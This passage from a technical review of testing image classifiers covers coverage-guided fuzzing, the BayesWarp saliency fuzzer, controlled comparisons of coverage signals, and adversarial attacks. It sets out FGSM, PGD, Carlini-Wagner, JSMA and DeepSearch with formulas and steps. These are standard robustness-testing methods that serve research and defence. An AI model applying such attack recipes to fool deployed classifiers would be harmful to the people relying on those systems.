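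Eniser and colleagues also ran the procedure on randomly chosen neurons, distributed similarly over the layers, a control that many of the fuzzing papers lack. On one MNIST network, accuracy on the changed images was 16% when DeepFault raised the single most suspicious neuron according to Ochiai, and 59% when it raised a random one. On CIFAR-10, the third measure, D*, did no better than random choice. With ten neurons on the first CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 90% for D* and 79% for random neurons. D* had selected mostly neurons in early layers, and increasing those seems to affect the decision less. The CIFAR-10 networks were weak to begin with, at 70% to 76% accuracy.

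*Efficient Hit-Spectrum-Guided Fast Gradient Sign Method* (Rashedi and Schupp, 2025) presents a successor that aims for a chosen wrong class and saves memory by running the gradient through only the first part of the network. On MobileNet-V3, a compact image classifier, the attack caused 6.7% of 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to be classified as the target class when that part held 0.02% of the parameters, and 60.2% when it held 36%. For 1,000 images on each of two models, the method used a third of the memory of the one-step attack FGSM but took about 550 seconds, compared with 100 for FGSM. Running FGSM in smaller batches would also reduce its memory use.

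Rashedi and Schupp set no strict limit on perturbation size, and they note that the changed MNIST digits were hardly recognizable and had started to look like a 0, the target class. Some of the reported failures on MNIST are therefore probably correct answers.

### BayesWarp step by step

BayesWarp, the fuzzer that Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, is the most developed attempt to fuzz a region taken from a saliency map. It comes in three versions, which use Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. For each seed, it goes through these steps:

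1. Compute the saliency map and rescale it to between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, which is 78 pixels on MNIST.
3. Group the kept pixels that touch, including diagonally. Drop groups smaller than 25 pixels on MNIST, 50 on CIFAR-10 or 250 on ImageNet.
4. Draw a box around each group. Merge two boxes if their overlap exceeds 0.3 of their combined area or if their centers are less than 6 pixels apart.
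5. Take boxes in order of total saliency, as long as together they cover no more than 60% of the image. These boxes are the region.
6. Lay a coarse grid over the region: 1 × 1 on MNIST, 2 × 2 on CIFAR-10 and 4 × 4 on ImageNet. A mutation consists of an amount to brighten or darken at each grid point, with smooth transitions in between.
7. Choose the wrong class with the highest confidence on the seed as the target, and search for mutations that move the prediction toward it. Record every input whose label differs from the seed's, and keep searching.
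8. When the budget for that target runs out, return to the unchanged seed and move on to the next most likely class.

Step 7 needs a number to maximize. With T for the model's confidence in the target class and O for its confidence in the original class, Duan and colleagues use

f = λT − (1 − λ)O, where λ = T / (T + O).

They describe λ as an adaptive weight that first emphasizes lowering O and later raising T. But substituting λ into the formula gives (T² − O²) / (T + O), which equals T − O. If the model is 90% confident in "cat" and 5% in "dog", both formulas give f = −0.85. The search therefore maximizes the difference between the two confidences, and the weighting has no effect.

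BayesWarp looks for high values of f by Bayesian optimization. This method fits a statistical model to the mutations tried so far, which predicts the value of f for an untried mutation (μ) and the uncertainty of that prediction (σ). BayesWarp samples 32 candidate steps, takes the one with the highest μ + σ and runs the network on the result. A candidate with μ = −0.40 and σ = 0.25 scores −0.15, so it is chosen over one with μ = −0.30 and σ = 0.05, which scores −0.25. The less certain candidate might turn out much better, and trying it gives the model more information. If a step brings too little progress, BayesWarp adds a little random noise.

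The grid sizes limit this search. On MNIST, the 1 × 1 grid has only one value to choose, so apart from the noise, every mutation brightens or darkens the whole region evenly. On ImageNet, the search has to set 16 grid points, and 10,000 mutations split evenly over 999 wrong classes would allow only about ten tries per class.

### BayesWarp's results

Duan and colleagues used 100 seeds per dataset and allowed each tool 10,000 mutations per seed. They compared BayesWarp with NSGen, with SUNTest, which looks for suspicious neurons much as DeepFault does, and with ADAPT, which follows gradients to activate more neurons. Each baseline ran on only two of the three datasets. The table gives the mean number of failures over five runs, rounded to the nearest ten.

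| Model (dataset) | Best baseline | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 1,820 (ADAPT) | 2,360 | 2,620 | 3,190 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 1,650 (SUNTest) | 2,550 | 3,660 | 3,830 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 4,120 (NSGen) | 4,220 | 4,390 | 4,750 |
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 4,090 (NSGen) | 4,600 | 4,850 | 5,260 |
| VGG-19 (ImageNet) | 4,630 (NSGen) | 5,210 | 6,150 | 5,750 |
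| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 4,390 (NSGen) | 5,110 | 6,240 | 5,600 |

BayesWarp with SmoothGrad outperformed the best baseline by 75% and 132% on the two MNIST networks, but by only 15% to 29% on the larger ones. It caused a failure from 47% and 49% of seeds on the MNIST networks. On the larger networks, both it and NSGen caused a failure from every seed. Time per failure improved less, and on ResNet-50 two of the three BayesWarp versions were slightly slower than NSGen.

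It isn't clear what the failure counts mean. Duan and colleagues define them as totals, but several of the exact figures end in .1 or .5, which is impossible for the mean of five whole numbers. They may be averages per seed. Fewer than 1% of the million mutated inputs were failures if the counts are totals, but on ImageNet more than half were if the counts are averages. The tools rank the same either way.

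A more important gap is that none of the three baselines is a gradient-based attack on the model's loss. BayesWarp needs gradients to compute its maps, so anyone who can run it could also run such an attack. Duan and colleagues did compare BayesWarp with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on variety, image quality and usefulness for retraining, but not on the number of failures or the share of seeds that failed.

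An ablation removed one component at a time from the SmoothGrad version of BayesWarp. Without the salient region, BayesWarp mutated the whole image and found only 47% to 60% as many failures. The share of seeds that led to a failure fell from 100% to between 46% and 59% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while the number of failures per failing seed barely changed. Image quality also fell, with the Fréchet Inception Distance more than doubling on every model and the average CLIP similarity to the seed dropping from about 0.92 to between 0.73 and 0.79.

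These effects are large, but they don't show that the saliency map's region was the right one. The experiment compares that region only with the whole image, not with a random region of the same size and shape. On MNIST, mutating the whole image means brightening or darkening it evenly, and almost any patch might do better. A random region is the first control a tester should add, and it would take little extra work.

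The other part of the ablation is harder to believe. Replacing Bayesian optimization with random sampling left 5.0% of the failures on each of the six models, although the networks, image sizes and grids all differ. Six separate experiments would be very unlikely to agree that closely, and the paper doesn't explain it. On MNIST there is only one number to choose, so 10,000 random tries should cover almost everything the optimizer can reach, yet the share of failing seeds on LeNet-4 fell from 47% to 3%. The random version may have lost something else, such as the noise steps. Until someone reproduces this result, it is weak evidence for Bayesian optimization.

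Duan and colleagues also trained each model for ten more epochs on 1,000 of the failures BayesWarp had found. Test accuracy rose by 0.44 percentage points on LeNet-5, 0.41 on ResNet-18 and 0.74 on ResNet-50. These gains were larger than those from the other fuzzers' failures, and the same training on AutoAttack's images lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points. But Duan and colleagues didn't try 1,000 ordinary or randomly mutated images, so extra training alone might account for part of these small gains.

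### How far to trust a map

A saliency map computed on a seed describes the model's decision at or near that seed. BayesWarp chooses its region at the start and keeps it for the whole search, but the pixels that matter may change as the image moves toward another class. Keeping the same region is probably harmless with a small budget, but with a large one it makes sense to recompute the map for any corpus member that has moved far from its seed.

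The choice of saliency method also affects how many failures a fuzzer finds. BayesWarp's three versions differ only in how they compute the map, but on LeNet-5 they found about 2,550, 3,660 and 3,830 failures. SmoothGrad did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Integrated Gradients did best on ImageNet. Duan and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse maps miss fine details, that Integrated Gradients can produce scattered regions, and that SmoothGrad's averaging gives steadier ones. This doesn't explain why Integrated Gradients did best on ImageNet. A tester who has time for only one method can choose it more safely after a short trial of two or three on the actual model.

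Some maps hardly depend on the model at all. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, is the best-known example. It tends to trace the edges in an image, and its maps can look much the same after someone replaces the trained weights with random ones. A fuzzer that follows such a map is really following the outlines of objects. Checking for this takes a few minutes:

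1. Compute maps for a few dozen seeds.
2. Replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the maps again.
3. Measure how much the top 10% of pixels overlap between the two sets.

If the overlap is large, the map mostly reflects the image. A small overlap shows only that the map depends on the weights, and it could still highlight the wrong pixels.

Even with an accurate map, a fuzzer can miss failures. A classifier may label a picture "cow" partly because of the grass, and a mask around the animal keeps the fuzzer from changing the grass. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the attack that could only change pixels outside the main object still succeeded on 78.2% of images. Their region came from an object detector, so it marked where the object was, not what Inception-v3 depended on. A gradient map might include some of the background, but a threshold at the top 10% would still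 exclude most of it. A simple precaution is to spend part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, on mutations outside the region and to count those failures separately.

A saliency-guided fuzzer can look better than it is if the tester evaluates it with a measure related to saliency. On LeNet-4, BayesWarp reached 37.4% "critical neuron coverage", against 17.0% for ADAPT. This measure counts a neuron as critical if the product of its activation and its gradient is among the top 10% in its layer, so it relies on the same kind of gradient as the saliency map. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't independent and that the measure may favor their tool. BayesWarp found more failures than ADAPT, but its ordinary neuron coverage was lower, at 59.8% against 74.6%.

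## Testing whether coverage guidance helps

A coverage-guided fuzzer would find some failures without its coverage signal, because random mutations cause mistakes on their own. Keeping mutated inputs also lets changes build up, whichever inputs the fuzzer keeps. To measure what coverage adds, a tester can run the same fuzzer in three versions:

| Version | Which mutated inputs enter the corpus |
|---|---|
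| Coverage on | Those that raise coverage |
| Random signal | The same number from each batch, picked at random |
| Coverage off | None. Each test applies a fresh chain of mutations to a seed |

All three versions use the same seeds, mutations, input limits and oracle, and the same rule for dividing tests among the seeds. If the coverage run keeps 4 inputs from a batch of 100, the random run keeps 4 random inputs from its own batch. The gap between the random run and the run without coverage measures the benefit of having a corpus. The gap between the coverage run and the random run measures the information in the coverage signal, so a tester who can do only two runs should choose the coverage run and the random run.

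The versions being compared also need mutation chains of the same depth. DeepHunter may have found no failures on ResNet-20 only because its stalled corpus limited it to single mutations. A tester can limit every version to, for example, five successive mutations, and should also record the average depth, since averages can differ under the same limit.

Giving every run the same number of inputs shows whether the coverage signal is informative, but an equal time limit is needed to show whether the signal is worth the time it takes to compute.

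Because the runs share seeds, the tester can compare them seed by seed. For example, only the coverage run might find a failure near 14 of 100 seeds, only the random run near 4, and the two might agree on the other 82. If the signals were equally good, each of the 18 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either run, and a split this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. A split of 10 to 8 could easily happen by chance. Repeating each run several times would also show how much the results vary by chance.

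Most published evidence comes from weaker designs, which differ in what they vary and what they hold fixed.

### Switching coverage on and off

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, came closest to comparing fuzzing with and without coverage guidance. They tested YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on photographs of crowds. They mutated the images with natural changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness, position and scale, or with Daedalus, an attack that floods the detector's output with false boxes. A mutated image counted as a failure if the detector's precision fell to 60% or less of its value on the original, or 30% or less in a stricter version. With coverage guidance on, the mutated image also had to reach higher coverage than the original.

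They then retrained the detector on the failures. The table gives the average improvement in precision over the original detector.

| Failures used for retraining | Tested on | Coverage on | Coverage off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mutations | Clean images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural mutations | Attacked images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural mutations | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Attack | Clean images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
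| Attack | Attacked images | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Attack | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |

Results were better without coverage guidance in five of the six rows, but the differences are too small to show that coverage guidance does harm. Each "off" figure averages only two models. For example, the two that learned from natural mutations improved by 58.3% and 68.6% on attacked images, a ten-point gap that came from the failure threshold or from chance.

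The experiment also tests something narrower than coverage guidance. Pavlitskaya and colleagues used coverage mainly to filter failures they had already found, which could only shrink the set. Coverage influenced the search only in a second stage, when they mutated the natural failures again. Their result suggests that failures that raise coverage are no more useful for retraining than other failures, but it doesn't show which method finds more failures.

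### Turning coverage up inside an attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, increased the pressure toward coverage gradually. They started from two gradient-based attacks. PGD takes repeated small steps that raise the model's loss and keeps the result within the perturbation budget, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label. To each they added a term that rewards spreading activation evenly across a layer, which makes inactive neurons fire. Average attack success fell as they gave this term more weight:

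| Weight on the coverage term | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

They built 2,095 test suites of 100 images each, for eight networks that classify digits, classify small photographs or steer a car. For each network and attack, at each of four activation thresholds, they calculated the correlation between a suite's neuron coverage and its attack success. Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative. Only two were strongly positive (above 0.7), and both came from the same digit classifier under the same attack.

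Harel-Canada and colleagues also checked the naturalness and output balance of test suites. They measured naturalness with Fréchet Inception Distance and the related Inception Score, leaving out the digits. Higher coverage correlated strongly with more natural images in 1 of 64 results and with less natural ones in 44. They scored output balance by how evenly the model's predictions spread over the ten classes, from 0 if all predictions name one class to 1 if they spread equally. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with balance in 3 of 64 results and a negative one in 21. They explain that some classes activate more neurons than others, so the search for coverage pushes images toward those classes.

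This is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal in itself. It is weaker evidence about whether coverage is worse than a random signal, because adding any second goal leaves less of the small perturbation for the attack. A useful control would be an unrelated term with the same weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their finding as a lack of correlation and don't say that coverage is useless.

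### Holding the size of the test suite fixed

Test-suite size can create a correlation between coverage and failures. Adding almost any images to a test set raises coverage, but several papers that proposed criteria concluded that their criterion was sensitive to errors because coverage rose when they added adversarial examples. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) measured 58.5% k-multisection coverage on ResNet-20 with 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.8%, and adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%.

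They then held suite size fixed. For each of nine dataset-model pairs, they drew 500 suites, each a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and tested whether suites with more adversarial inputs had higher coverage. Repeating this for each attack that suited the data gave 29 cases. The table counts the cases, at 1,000 inputs per suite, in which the correlation was at least moderate (0.4 or more in either direction).

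| Criterion | Positive | Negative | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0 | 2 | 29 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 2 | 8 | 29 |
| k-multisection coverage | 1 | 7 | 29 |
| Boundary coverage | 3 | 1 | 29 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 5 | 1 | 29 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood-based | 13 | 0 | 29 |
| Surprise coverage, distance-based | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The criteria that count neurons did poorly, and the likelihood-based version of surprise coverage clearly did best, probably because it compares inputs with the training data. But its performance depends heavily on its settings. Chen and colleagues first set the upper limit of the surprise scale to the largest value in the test data. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation for FGSM examples fell from 0.91 to 0.08 on LeNet-5 and from 0.71 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. A tester with a new model wouldn't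 know in advance which limit to choose.

They also drew suites containing only ordinary images and compared each suite's coverage with the model's error rate on it. About 74% of these results showed no significant correlation, and none showed even a moderate positive one. Part of the reason is that errors are rare. LeNet-5 is 98.7% accurate, so it misclassifies about 13 images in a suite of 1,000 ordinary ones, and the error rate hardly varies between suites.

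### Comparing coverage with the variety of the images

Coverage needs access to the model's internals, so it should at least do better than a measure that looks only at the images. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested this on ordinary images. They used VGG-16, trained on ImageNet, to turn each image into a list of features, whatever model was under test. The geometric diversity of a set of images is

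G = det(V × Vᵀ),

where each row of V holds one image's features and det is the determinant. It is the squared volume that the rows span. Two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a diversity of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give only 0.01.

To avoid counting the same weakness many times, they also grouped misclassified images with similar features and similar wrong answers, and treated each group as one fault. To test this grouping, they retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on part of one group at a time. Its accuracy averaged 66.6% on the group it had trained on and 27.7% on the others, so the groups seem to reflect largely separate problems.

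One study drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six combinations of model and dataset. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 settings. Seven coverage criteria, each tested in the same 30 settings, had such a correlation in 18 of 210 tests. K-multisection coverage did best with 5 of 30, likelihood-based surprise had 3, and distance-based surprise had none. If coverage and faults were unrelated, chance would produce about 5 in 210, so coverage may be weakly related to faults.

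The correlations for geometric diversity were consistent but weak. On ResNet-20 they ranged from 0.26 to 0.37, so diversity accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in the ranking of the sets. Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied how to judge existing images, not how to generate new ones, and their measure would need changes before a fuzzer could use it. The determinant is zero when two images have identical features or when a set has more images than features. The many slightly altered copies of one seed in a fuzzer's corpus would also push it toward zero.

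A simple adaptation would keep a mutated image when its VGG-16 features are far from those of every image already kept. This is TensorFuzz's rule with activations from a separate network, and it would make a useful fourth version of the controlled comparison. If it performs as well as coverage guidance, the tester doesn't need the model's internals to guide the search.

### Whether covered models are more robust

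Developers often retrain a model on the inputs that a fuzzer finds, hoping that a model tested with higher coverage will be harder to fool. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 on MNIST or CIFAR-10, then produced the other 75 by attacking each with three methods and retraining it separately on the adversarial examples from each attack. They measured robustness with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest input change that would alter a model's answer, and the Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change with the input.

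Models with higher neuron coverage on the standard test set had slightly lower CLEVER scores, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong-activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with the CLEVER score, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. After retraining, the models whose test suites had gained the most coverage were no more robust than the others, and for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10 they were somewhat less robust.

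These results are evidence against using coverage to certify a model's quality. They are less relevant to fuzzing, because the experiment compares different models on similar tests, while a fuzzer compares different inputs on one model. The retraining images came from attacks that ignored coverage, so the study can't show how useful a coverage-guided corpus would be. Dong and colleagues found that some correlations changed direction between families of networks, most noticeably for GoogLeNet, whose layers are unusually wide.

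### Why the signal is weak

Branch coverage works for ordinary programs partly because inputs that take the same path tend to behave alike, and a new branch may contain a bug that no earlier input could have reached. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argue that the regions defined by neural coverage criteria differ because adversarial examples are spread throughout them, while ordinary images occupy very few.

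If the range of each of LeNet-1's 52 neurons is split into only two sections, the sections combine to form 2⁵² regions, or about 4.5 quadrillion. MNIST has 70,000 images, so nearly every region contains no ordinary image, and there is little reason to expect a fuzzer to find more failures in a new region than in the last one.

Li and colleagues conclude that the failures that earlier work credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that looked for errors. In DLFuzz, for example, the class-score part of the objective is already an attack, so comparing DLFuzz with other tools can't show what the neuron part contributes. They present their experiments as preliminary, but the later studies fit their argument.

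Saturation is a separate problem, because the starting inputs can already cover most neurons. DeepHunter's seeds alone reached 76.3% neuron coverage on LeNet-5, which left little for the search to add. Unaltered images activated an average of 85.6% of neurons at a threshold of 0 in the networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, and the coverage term raised this by only about a twentieth.

Boundary coverage avoids saturation, since DeepHunter's seeds reached only 0.1% of it on ResNet-20. But any input that pushes neurons outside their training range raises it, whether or not the model makes a mistake. Chen and colleagues found that boundary and strong-activation coverage increased much more with FGSM's examples than with those of the other attacks on image classifiers. They attribute this to FGSM's larger changes, which sometimes produce images irrelevant to the task. A fuzzer guided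 by these criteria may therefore drift toward strange images.

Coverage also differs between classes. *NCCR* (2025), which proposes a robustness measure based on changes in neuron coverage, reports that images of the same class produce very similar outputs on the same neuron. It concludes that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable. A fuzzer can gain coverage by making an image of one class look more like a class it hasn't yet sampled, and the model's new activations may be a correct response to the changed image. A tester can reduce this effect by drawing the same number of seeds from every class.

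Finally, the neurons that change may have little to do with the decision, and a decision can go wrong without much change in coverage. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested their original detector on clean images and on images with corruptions such as blur and noise. Its precision fell from 43.5% on the clean images to 25.3% on the corrupted ones, while neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 fell only from 64.8% to 63.7%.

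### Replies from newer criteria

The strongest reply to this evidence is that most of it concerns simple criteria, and better ones might guide a search well. NeuraL Coverage (NLC), for example, accounts for how neurons vary together. Kim and colleagues reviewed the experiments that Yuan and colleagues ran to support NLC, and disagree with how the test suites were judged.

One of those experiments compared a test set of 10,000 real images with suites made by adding noise to only 100 of them. Yuan and colleagues assumed that a good criterion must give the real images the highest score because they are more diverse. Kim and colleagues object that diversity depends on where one measures it. Two images that look alike to a person may still produce very different activations in the model, so the noisy copies may be diverse in their activations.

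Another experiment compared ordinary test images with a suite of 1,000 images whose adversarial perturbations didn't change the model's answer. Yuan and colleagues argued that the ordinary images should score higher, because there were ten times as many and the perturbed ones caused no mistakes. Only NLC gave them the higher score. Kim and colleagues reply that the perturbed images lie close to the model's decision boundaries, where a tester should want more tests. They add that a suite made up entirely of failures might deserve a low coverage score, since it leaves normal behavior untested.

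Yuan and colleagues also used NLC to guide mutation. Kim and colleagues call that experiment straightforward and properly designed, and they accept that NLC could be useful for generating tests. So it is reasonable to try NLC in a fuzzer, but it doesn't always perform best. TensorFuzz's simpler distance rule beat it in one of the NSGen experiments.

Causality-aware coverage addresses the problem of irrelevant neurons by counting only connections through which one neuron influences the next. But those connections don't necessarily contribute to wrong answers, so a suite could exercise many of them without containing any input the model gets wrong. Better scores for suites with adversarial inputs therefore wouldn't show whether the criterion helps a search. Testing that would take the three-way comparison.

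Another defense is that coverage measures the diversity of a test suite and was never meant to predict errors. This defense works if the tester cares about diversity in the model's activations. A list of neurons that no test has activated can show that a suite is missing something, such as night-time photographs. The defense works less well for diversity in the images themselves, since Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and the diversity of their image sets.

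### A 2026 comparison of signals

In the largest recent experiment on image fuzzing, Vekariya and colleagues compared seven criteria with one another. They ran each criterion with three ways of choosing seeds on four datasets, for 84 configurations of 15,000 iterations each. They then retrained each model on the failures and tested it on held-out fuzzed images. Accuracy on those images rose by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between criteria. Accuracy on the original test set fell by an average of 0.37 points.

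Fuzzing guided by latent space class dispersion, which uses the distance between an input's activations and the average activations for its class, took about 128 minutes per run. Neuron coverage took about 8.7 times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

The seven signals were quite different but gave similar results. This could be because the mutations caused most of the improvement, or because all seven signals were equally good. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no configuration used a random signal or ran without coverage. The held-back images also came from the same kinds of mutation as the training images, such as fog and motion blur. A model trained on foggy images will probably improve on other foggy images, however the fuzzer chose the training images.

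Seed selection affected how widely the fuzzer searched much more than coverage guidance did. TensorFuzz's selection method found failures from 7% of the seeds on average, and DeepHunter's from 65%. A new method that stops selecting an original seed after about 100 mutations reached 78%. A tester who compares two complete fuzzers may therefore credit the coverage criterion with an advantage that comes from seed selection. Using the new method in every version of the controlled comparison would prevent this.

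Using their fastest signal is also closer to searching for errors directly than to measuring novelty. The fuzzer keeps a mutated image if its activations lie farther from the center of the correct class than its parent's did, even if the image resembles hundreds that the fuzzer has already tried.

### Searching for mistakes directly

In *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, Wang, Choi and colleagues argue that testers should give priority to inputs that are more likely to be misclassified. Testers of ordinary software explore widely because they don't know where the bugs are and a program gives little warning before it crashes. A classifier has a well-defined kind of failure, misclassification, and its scores often show how close an input is to being misclassified. Wang and colleagues derive six measures for choosing inputs and report that these consistently revealed more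 errors than diversity measures did. Diversity was an especially weak guide to failures caused by small perturbations.

Coverage guidance can discard inputs that are close to being misclassified. Suppose a seed has a margin, the original class's lead over its closest rival, of 2.0. One mutated copy has a margin of 0.2 and activates no new neurons, and another has a margin of 1.9 and activates three new ones. Coverage guidance keeps the second copy and discards the first, while a fuzzer guided by the margin keeps the first. Margin guidance also needs only the class scores, so it can test a model whose internals are hidden.

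Directed search tends to return to the seeds that are easiest to break, as Zhang and Sui's batch fuzzer does. Coverage is one way to prevent this, but a tester can also spread the search without reading any activations, by capping the number of mutations per seed or moving on to another wrong class after each failure. The margin is also a less reliable guide when the fuzzer makes large changes such as heavy fog, because a small margin on one image is weaker evidence about a very different one. Wang and colleagues warn that each of their measures works well only within its proper scope.

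A margin-guided version is therefore a natural addition to the controlled comparison, with the same cap on mutations per seed as the other versions. If coverage does better than the random signal but worse than the margin, the activations carry some information about failures, but the class scores carry more and take almost no computation to read.

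## Comparing fuzzing with gradient-based attacks

A fuzzer guided by the margin searches directly for mistakes, but it has to try each change to find out whether it helps. A gradient-based attack computes the effect of a small change to every pixel in one backward pass, then moves all the pixels together in the harmful direction. When each pixel can change only slightly and the model is an ordinary image classifier, fuzzing can rarely compete with a gradient-based attack. Fuzzing does better when the gradients are useless or unavailable, or when the allowed changes are ones like rotation and fog.

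### Four attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where L is the model's loss, y is the correct label, ε is the perturbation budget, and the sign function returns +1, −1 or 0 for each input value. Suppose the loss gradient for a model with two inputs is (−13, 8) and the budget is 0.03. The first input falls by 0.03, the second rises by 0.03, and the loss rises by about 0.03 × (13 + 8) = 0.63. The cost is one forward and one backward pass.

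The estimate of 0.63 assumes that the gradient stays the same along the way, which is only roughly true of a real network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and the clipping returns every pixel to within ε of the original image. On CIFAR-10, a common setting is ten steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Ten steps in one direction would move a pixel by 20/255, so there is room to reverse a pixel that an early step moved the wrong way. PGD usually starts from a random point inside the budget, and different starting points can lead to different failures.

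The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In its untargeted form it minimizes

‖δ‖² + c × max(margin(x + δ), 0),

where δ is the change to the image. While the margin is positive, the second term pushes it down. Once the label has changed, only the first term remains, and it shrinks the change. The attack repeats the whole optimization for several values of c. It also writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and adjusts w, so that no pixel can leave the range from 0 to 1. It is effective but slow, and Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, put its cost at often thousands of iterations.

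The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels by a lot. To push an image toward a wrong class t, it gives each pixel the score

Sᵢ = |∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ| × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, summing over all classes j other than t,

where Fⱼ is the model's output for class j. The score is 0 if raising the pixel lowers the output for t or raises the combined output for the other classes. A pixel that raises the target output by 3 per unit and lowers the others by 2 scores 6. One that raises the target output by 5 but the others by 1 scores 0. If F holds probabilities, which always add up to 1, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, so the second factor adds information only when F holds the raw class scores.

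JSMA needs a backward pass for every class, and it compares pixels in pairs. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels and about 524,000 pairs, while a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has about 1.26 billion pairs. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this computation. It computes one gradient for lowering the current class's score and another for raising the scores of all the other classes, rescales the two and adds them. It repeats this for the most likely wrong classes, up to 10 on CIFAR and 32 on ImageNet, until an attempt succeeds. The table gives the share of images whose label changed when each attack could alter 8 pixels on CIFAR or 196 on ImageNet, with the time per image in brackets.

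| Dataset | Random pixels | Original JSMA | FastJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 43.8% (11.8 ms) | 44.0% (0.34 ms) |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 43.9% (61.2 ms) | 45.3% (0.75 ms) |
| ImageNet | 3.0% | ran out of memory | 54.9% (7.9 ms) |

A weighted variant of JSMA did better on CIFAR-10, at 51.6%, but took 8.6 ms per image. Compared with the random column, using the gradient multiplies the success rate by about 6 on CIFAR-10 and by 18 on ImageNet.

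The linear classifier from the discussion of saliency maps, with its 78 strong inputs and 706 weak ones, shows how differently these attacks spread a change. Suppose a seed has a margin of 0.5 and each input can move by up to 1. The smallest change that removes the margin depends on which kind of size the attack limits:

| Attack | Inputs changed | Largest change to one input | Total (L2) size |
|---|---|---|---|
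| FGSM or PGD | 784 | 0.067 | 1.88 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 784 | 0.118 | 1.08 |
| JSMA | 10 | 1 | 3.16 |

An attack can therefore fail under one kind of limit and succeed easily under another. The tester has to choose the limit before choosing the attack.

### Why gradients are efficient

On the same classifier with a budget of 0.1, one gradient step lowers the score by 0.74, while changes from random-sign steps have a standard deviation of 0.046. One gradient step is therefore enough to overcome a margin of 0.5, but a random step would need a change of about 11 standard deviations.

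| Margin of the seed | One gradient step | Average number of random tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | succeeds | about 7 |
| 0.15 | succeeds | roughly 2,000 |
| 0.5 | succeeds | more than 10²⁵ |
| 0.8 | fails | no try can succeed |

At a thousand inputs per second, 10²⁵ tries would take far longer than the age of the universe. For the seed with a margin of 0.05, random mutation is adequate, since seven forward passes take little more compute than one forward and one backward pass. A fuzzer that makes independent random changes will therefore report many failures near fragile seeds and none near robust ones, even if both have a failure within the budget.

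The advantage of a gradient step over a random step grows with the number of input dimensions. If all d dimensions have equal weights, a gradient step moves the score √d times as far as a typical random step. This factor is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a color image of 224 × 224 pixels.

### Searching without gradients

Independent random changes are a weak form of fuzzing, because a fuzzer can keep the changes that help and build on them. Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis (2019), in *DeepSearch*, built a black-box attack on this idea. It needs the model's class scores but no activations or gradients. For a classifier with two classes, it works like this:

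1. Take one pixel and set it to the highest value the budget allows, leaving all the others alone.
2. Run the model. If the original class's score fell, note the high value for this pixel, and otherwise the low one.
3. Do the same for every other pixel, each time starting from the unchanged image.
4. Set all the pixels to their noted values together, and check the label.
5. If the label hasn't changed, repeat from the new image, staying within the budget around the original.

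Zhang and colleagues prove that, on a linear classifier, DeepSearch's first round finds the point with the lowest score in the allowed region. FGSM reaches the same point in one step. DeepSearch needs one query per input value, or 784 queries for an MNIST digit, 3,072 for a CIFAR image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 color image. It runs later rounds because real networks are only approximately linear, even in a small region.

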